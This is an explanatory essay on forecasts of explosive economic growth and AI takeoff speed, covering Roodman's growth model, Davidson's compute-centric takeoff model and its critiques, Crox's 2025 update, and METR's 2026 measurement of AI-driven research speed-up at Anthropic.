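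Whether or not AGI arrives by 2036, the outcome will provide little evidence about whether Davidson's 8% was a sensible prior. A forecaster who said 50% would have given AGI's arrival by then about six times as much probability as Davidson did, while Davidson gave its non-arrival less than twice as much as that forecaster. Some events given an 8% chance will happen even if the method is perfectly calibrated, so testing it requires many technologies. Davidson suggested listing the inventions that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking how the method would have done, but he left this to future research.

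### Twelve thousand years of growth

If economic history gave strong reasons to rule out growth of 20 to 30% a year, it would also rule out transformative AI in Cotra's sense. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Gross world product is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, or $400 a year for each of four million people, and ends at $73.6 trillion. Early doublings of the world economy probably took millennia, while the latest took 19 years.

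Exponential growth can't produce this pattern, because an economy that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. In Roodman's model the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Leaving out random shocks, it is

growth rate = a × Y^B

where Y is gross world product and a and B are constants estimated from the data. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times add up to a finite total. Output becomes infinite after 1/(B × current growth rate) years.

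Two points on Roodman's fitted curve are enough to calculate B. Output is $500 trillion ten years before the date when it becomes infinite and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which implies a B of about 0.56. Each doubling of the economy then raises its growth rate by nearly half. At 3% growth, the formula gives 1/(0.56 × 0.03), or about 60 years, until output becomes infinite, which puts that date near 2080.

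Roodman's median date is 2047 because the growth rate in his model depends on the size of the economy, not on recent growth. For 2019, the fitted curve gives an output of about $79 trillion, close to the true figure, but a growth rate of about 6.4%, twice the real one. At 6.4%, the formula gives a date 28 years after 2019, which is 2047. Davidson later built a variant tied to current growth, which Open Philanthropy published with his report on explosive growth. In this variant, the median for the first year of growth above 30% is 2082 instead of 2043, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870.

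Roodman hoped that adding random shocks would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but nearly every simulation still reaches it eventually. The shocks do change the timing considerably. In one simulated history the economy takes off by 3000 BCE, while in others it hasn't by 5000 CE. For simulations starting from 2019, the 95% range for the date of infinite output is 2031 to 2063, assuming the equation is right.

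His own checks give reasons to doubt it. For each date, he refitted the model to the earlier data and compared its predictions with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than 90% of the simulated values, so the industrial revolution seems to have broken with the earlier pattern. Since 1990, output has been lower than the model predicts. A similar extrapolation had already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected, evidently as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth peaked in 1968 and then fell by half.

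Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable. Output can't become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread and resources are limited, so the equation must stop being accurate before that point. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concluded that a spike or a plunge is more plausible than economists' models of steady growth imply, and that AI is the most likely cause of another explosion. This conclusion is easier to defend than the date, because it doesn't require the fitted curve to hold for another thirty years.

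### Whether AI could restart the acceleration

Roodman's curve describes the acceleration but doesn't explain why it stopped. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) offered an explanation and used it to assess the chance of explosive growth by 2100. Explosive growth here means growth above 30% a year, which would double the world economy in less than three years.

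Roodman argues that for most of history, higher output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output further. Ideas have this effect because any number of people can use the same one at once. In his example, if the world doubles its workers, machines and skills, output doubles, because there is in effect a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles too, output quadruples. There is then four times as much to reinvest, so in the next round every input, including technology, triples and output grows ninefold.

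This loop broke in the richer countries around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they became wealthier, so higher output raised incomes without raising the population. Income per head in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since then. Davidson thinks that a growing number of researchers sustained this growth even as new ideas became harder to find. Since the United Nations expects population growth to slow, he expects economic growth to slow as well unless AI prevents it. He gave a probability of at least 25% that, by 2100, the world economy will take about 50 years to double.

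AI that can replace human workers would restore the loop, because people could use the extra output to build more AI. Most standard models of modern growth also produced explosive growth when Davidson let machines substitute for labour. He put the chance of developing such AI in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the chance that explosive growth would follow at more than a third. Multiplying the two gives at least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century. An appendix to the same report gives a figure of about 30%, so the 10% is best read as a minimum.

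Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed a draft, doubted the historical half of this argument. In the version on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson describes Garfinkel's alternative as one slow change in the growth rate between 1500 and 1900. Estimates of ancient output are so rough that growth may have been constant for thousands of years before 1500, in which case there was no long acceleration for the loop to explain.

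Davidson concedes that the data can't settle this. When he refitted Roodman's model without the figures from before 1300, the probability of explosive growth by 2100 was still above 50%, but it wasn't when he also dropped the figures up to 1600. He also cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were isolated from one another 10,000 years ago. By 1500, their level of technology followed the same order as their initial populations. The chance of five regions falling into that order by luck is 1 in 120, but they also differed in much besides population. Davidson adds that if growth has stepped up before, it could do so again, which is a reason not to rule out explosive growth but gives little reason to expect it.

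Economists have raised a different problem, which would remain even if Davidson were right about the past. Philippe Aghion and colleagues modelled an economy in which every task is essential, so growth depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve. Farming was once a large share of the economy, but machines made it so productive that it is now a small share, and further improvements barely affect total growth. Similarly, a few essential tasks that AI can't do could limit growth even if AI did everything else.

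Davidson replies that people may find ways to do without those tasks, and that growth could be very fast for a while before they constrain it. If people insist on human carers, for instance, the rest of the economy could grow explosively until care takes up most of their spending. Other possible limits include regulation, the supply of materials and the time that physical experiments take. He put the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than 50%, but said he had spent very little time on the question. His overall estimate depends heavily on this judgement, and there is little historical evidence to base it on, because no economy has ever automated nearly all of its work.

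Most economists did not expect explosive growth. In a 2018 survey, experts forecast on average that world income per head would grow 2.1% a year up to 2100, although the organisers didn't ask about explosive growth or mention AI as a possible cause. William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data up to 2014. Five of his seven tests found none, and simple extrapolation from the other two gave a date around 2100. In response, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040, but not his probability for the second half of the century.

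### Growth since the reports

World economic growth has remained near 3% a year, apart from the pandemic slump and rebound. American output and productivity growth were still within their usual range in late 2026. If the world economy has grown by an average of 3% a year since 2019, it now produces about $90 trillion a year in the dollars Roodman uses. His fitted curve gives about $133 trillion for 2026 and a growth rate above 8%. The gap is evidence against any forecast that simply extends the historical curve, including the forecast of 2047.

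Davidson expected growth to stay steady or slow down until AI could replace most workers, so ordinary growth in 2026 fits his view as well as it fits the view that bottlenecks will always prevent explosive growth. The bottleneck view would gain support if growth stayed near 3% for years after AI became able to do nearly every job more cheaply than people.

National statistics may also give little warning of explosive growth. If a sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year while the rest stands still, it adds only one percentage point to growth in the first year, but more than seven in the fourth. Davidson thought signs of explosive growth would appear in figures for machine learning before those for the whole economy.

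## Adding AI that speeds up AI research: the 2023 takeoff model

Cotra's model assumes that the weaker AI systems that precede transformative AI don't affect how fast compute prices fall or algorithms improve. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, dropped this assumption. He reasoned that AI able to do a fifth of the world's mental work would attract far more investment and do some of the research, so progress would speed up before AGI arrived.

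He wanted to know how long takeoff would last, defining it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their work and could make them within a year if they prioritised them.

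### How the loop works

Everything in the model depends on the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software means the efficiency of the training algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half the computation doubles effective compute. The loop has four steps:

1. **Effective compute sets the share of tasks that AI can perform.** Davidson's best guess was that 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020 would be enough for all cognitive tasks and 10^32 for 20% of them. (The online version of the model counts from 2022.)
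2. **AI takes over those tasks, and people move to the rest.** If AI does half the tasks in a field, people have twice as much time for each remaining one, so output at least doubles. Running many copies of the AI can raise it further, up to about eightfold, before the human tasks hold it back.
3. **The extra work improves chips and algorithms.** It also enlarges the economy, which leaves more money for training runs. Once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, the model assumes that investors "wake up" and raise spending quickly.
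4. **Better chips, better algorithms and more money increase effective compute**, and the loop starts again.

The third step has diminishing returns because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative research on algorithms yields about 1.25 doublings of software, while each doubling of cumulative hardware research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. If cumulative spending on algorithm research grows by 25% a year, software improves by about 31% a year and doubles in a little over two years. A field must keep growing to sustain that pace, since each doubling of cumulative research takes as much new research as all that came before it.

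The gap of four orders of magnitude between 20% and 100% automation is much less certain than these rates. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests five orders of magnitude. The relationship between brain size and intelligence in people suggests about two. He thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

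### From eight years to three

Without any help from AI, the crossing time is about eight years. Developers can gain one of the four orders of magnitude by devoting a larger share of the world's AI chips to the largest training run. The other three have to come from more chips, better chips and better algorithms, which together add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
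|---|---|
| Simple division, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with help from AI | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

The full model is slower at first because it includes delays and bottlenecks that the division leaves out. Letting AI do research then makes crossing the gap about two and a half times faster. The loop explains less of the last step, from five years to three. Some simulations assume that AGI needs relatively little compute, which rules out a wide gap, so the median gap falls to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Others assume that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI is already doing much of it when takeoff begins.

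The simulations gave a 10% chance that takeoff would last less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance that it would last more than 12.5 years. Davidson's own range was wider, from 0.3 to 20 years, partly because he allowed for sudden jumps in ability and for delays in putting AI to use. With Cotra's estimates of the compute required, the median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than hers. With every input at its best-guess value, the online model gives 2040.

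Davidson expected progress to be fastest after AGI. If AI does all the research on algorithms while the number of chips stays fixed, each doubling of software lets the same chips do twice as much research. With returns of 1.25, each doubling needs about 1.74 times as much new research as the one before, so it takes 1.74/2, or 87%, as long. With returns below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last. Davidson thought that acceleration was more likely than not, and that AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task would probably follow AGI within a year. He acknowledged that a shortage of computing power for experiments, or training runs that take months, could slow the acceleration.

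### What AI could automate and what it has automated

The three-year median describes what AI could do, which may be far ahead of what firms use it for. The full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes AI that can perform a task from AI that could automate it, which also requires enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone who does the task. Davidson didn't expect chips to be the main obstacle. At 2023 prices, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power equal to Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

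Davidson expected actual use of AI to grow more slowly. In a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that if AI stayed under human control, firms would need about ten years to go from using it for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%. His reasons were that new technologies usually take decades to affect growth, workers and organisations resist being replaced, and people would be wary of handing over important decisions. He expected much shorter delays inside AI companies, which face fewer regulations and have no customers to persuade when they use AI for their own research. He gave a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity while it was adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy. Measurements from inside AI companies therefore test his model better than growth figures do.

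### Criticisms of the model

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found that the model behaved strangely when its inputs changed. When the critic raised the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and kept the requirement for 20% automation at 10^32, investors woke up about two and a half years earlier, even though making the hardest tasks harder should not affect the easiest ones.

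The cause was a shortcut in the code, which calculates the requirements for every level of automation from the size of the gap between 20% and 100%. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI that automates 5% of tasks needs about 10^30.6 FLOP. Widening the gap to seven orders of magnitude lowers that to 10^29.5, less than a tenth as much. When the critic rewrote the code to remove this link, the same change in inputs no longer moved the early milestones, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

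Commenting on a draft of the critique, Davidson suggested that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20% mark, they may be close together below it too. That is a reason to expect some link, but it doesn't justify the one in the code. The problem doesn't undermine the result for his best-guess inputs, where he could check whether the early milestones looked reasonable. It matters more for the simulations, which vary the gap thousands of times.

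The critic also disputed one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI. This follows in the model because a wide gap lets useful but limited AI arrive sooner and help with the research. But whatever makes takeoff slow in reality might also make AI less helpful. If firms struggle to fit AI into their work, for example, the last tasks will take longer to automate and AI will also contribute less to research. The critic entered inputs reflecting this and got a slower takeoff and a later AGI. Davidson's conclusion is true when only the gap changes, but the model can't show how often that happens in reality.

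Another reviewer accepted the loop but gave five separate reasons to expect later dates:

- Training data may get worse as AI-written text fills the internet and copyright holders restrict the use of their work.
- More computing power may not give models of the 2020 type the common sense they need for safety-critical jobs.
- Automation may raise economic output less than the model assumes, leaving less money to invest.
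- Researchers duplicate one another's work, and a larger penalty for this moves full automation from 2040 to 2045.
- A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, could cause a delay of about 20 months.

Davidson encouraged the reviewer to publish and partly agreed about data, although he thought AI-generated data might eventually be better than random internet text. He also thought common sense might come with scale. On investment, he replied that the share of output going to AI can rise even if output doesn't, and that new talent entering the field would offset some of the duplication. A commenter added that using AI to make every researcher twice as fast is different from hiring twice as many, so the duplication penalty may not apply.

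The reviewer's common-sense argument has held up worst. The reviewer expected models to remain tools that assist human workers until someone made a new breakthrough, and cited a 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved 33% of simple visual puzzles and people solved 91%. Models have since learned to complete software projects that take skilled people many hours.

Davidson called the treatment of investment a significant weakness. Spending in the model grows at one assumed rate before investors wake up to AI's potential and at a higher rate afterwards, without firms comparing the cost of a training run with the profit they expect from it. He conceded that AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to raise money for training runs costing much more than $5 billion. So far, revenue growth has given investors plenty of encouragement. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start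 of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026.

### The 2025 re-run and later models

In 2025 John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model. Effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, while the original settings gave about 2.5-fold. Correcting this alone moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

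Crox also estimated that the systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could already automate 2.5% of AI research. He put these systems at about 10^27 effective FLOP and kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more. Full automation would then need 2 × 10^32 FLOP, five thousand times less than Davidson's figure. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and his two changes together moved it to late 2028.

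The 2.5% is a guess. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable and said the figure was hard to ground in data. His best evidence was a METR test in which the leading models matched people given about four hours on a machine-learning research problem. But such problems have clear goals and automatic scoring, and success on them doesn't show what share of a researcher's paid work an AI could take over. The growth correction is based on measured trends, so 2034 is the better-supported date.

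Crox also wrote three scenarios, with full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in about 2035. His overall mean was 2030. He calculated these in spreadsheets that left out most of the feedback from AI to research until about a year before full automation. The mean therefore depends mainly on fast growth in compute and a low requirement, and reflects little of the feedback loop that made Davidson's model different from Cotra's. In the fastest scenario, AI automates every task by the end of 2026, which had not happened by early December.

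Later models kept different parts of Davidson's framework. Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, kept the links from compute to automated tasks and from automation to economic growth. It replaced the assumed spending, which Davidson had conceded was a weakness, with investment decisions that weigh costs against future benefits. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 kept the feedback from AI to algorithm research but left out automated chip design and the wider economy. It used METR's task time horizons to estimate when AI could take over programming, which avoids guessing what percentage of tasks today's systems can do. Davidson moved to the research organisation Forethought, where he studied whether better algorithms alone could produce accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips.

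### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

When Davidson wrote, the central claim, that AI would speed up AI research before AGI, was still a prediction. Testing it has been difficult. METR (2026) had been running an experiment comparing software developers working with and without AI, but reported in February that the results had become unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the experiment probably underestimated AI's benefit.

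Asking people directly gives higher but less reliable figures. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI tools made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt estimates that high. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that AI coding tools had more than doubled what each researcher there achieved, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

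The most direct test is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reported that growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

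Davidson's earlier figures allow a rough comparison. He expected that when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy, it would speed up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 if it had automated 20% of that research, and 1.8 if it had automated 40%. If progress at Anthropic has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has also sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.8. METR's finding therefore supports the claim that AI can speed up research well before it can do all of it. The speedup also came sooner than in Crox's central scenario, in which the overall pace of progress barely rose in 2026 and 2027.

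The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than choosing what to research.

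METR's assessment also leaves most of the loop untested. It covers one company's models and doesn't show whether AI is speeding up chip design or enlarging the economy enough to pay for bigger training runs. It also doesn't measure the gap between 20% and 100% automation, which affects the length of takeoff more than any other input except the compute that AGI requires. METR's tests of public models don't settle the size of that gap either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly but becoming harder to measure.

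Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in the assessment, also noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

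Whether this speedup compounds depends on the returns to research, which Davidson estimated at 1.25 from poor historical data. A single estimate of the current pace can't confirm that number. If new ideas are becoming harder to find as quickly as AI adds research effort, Anthropic could continue at twice its old speed without accelerating further. AGI would still come sooner than on the old trend, but without the near-vertical rise in Davidson's simulations.
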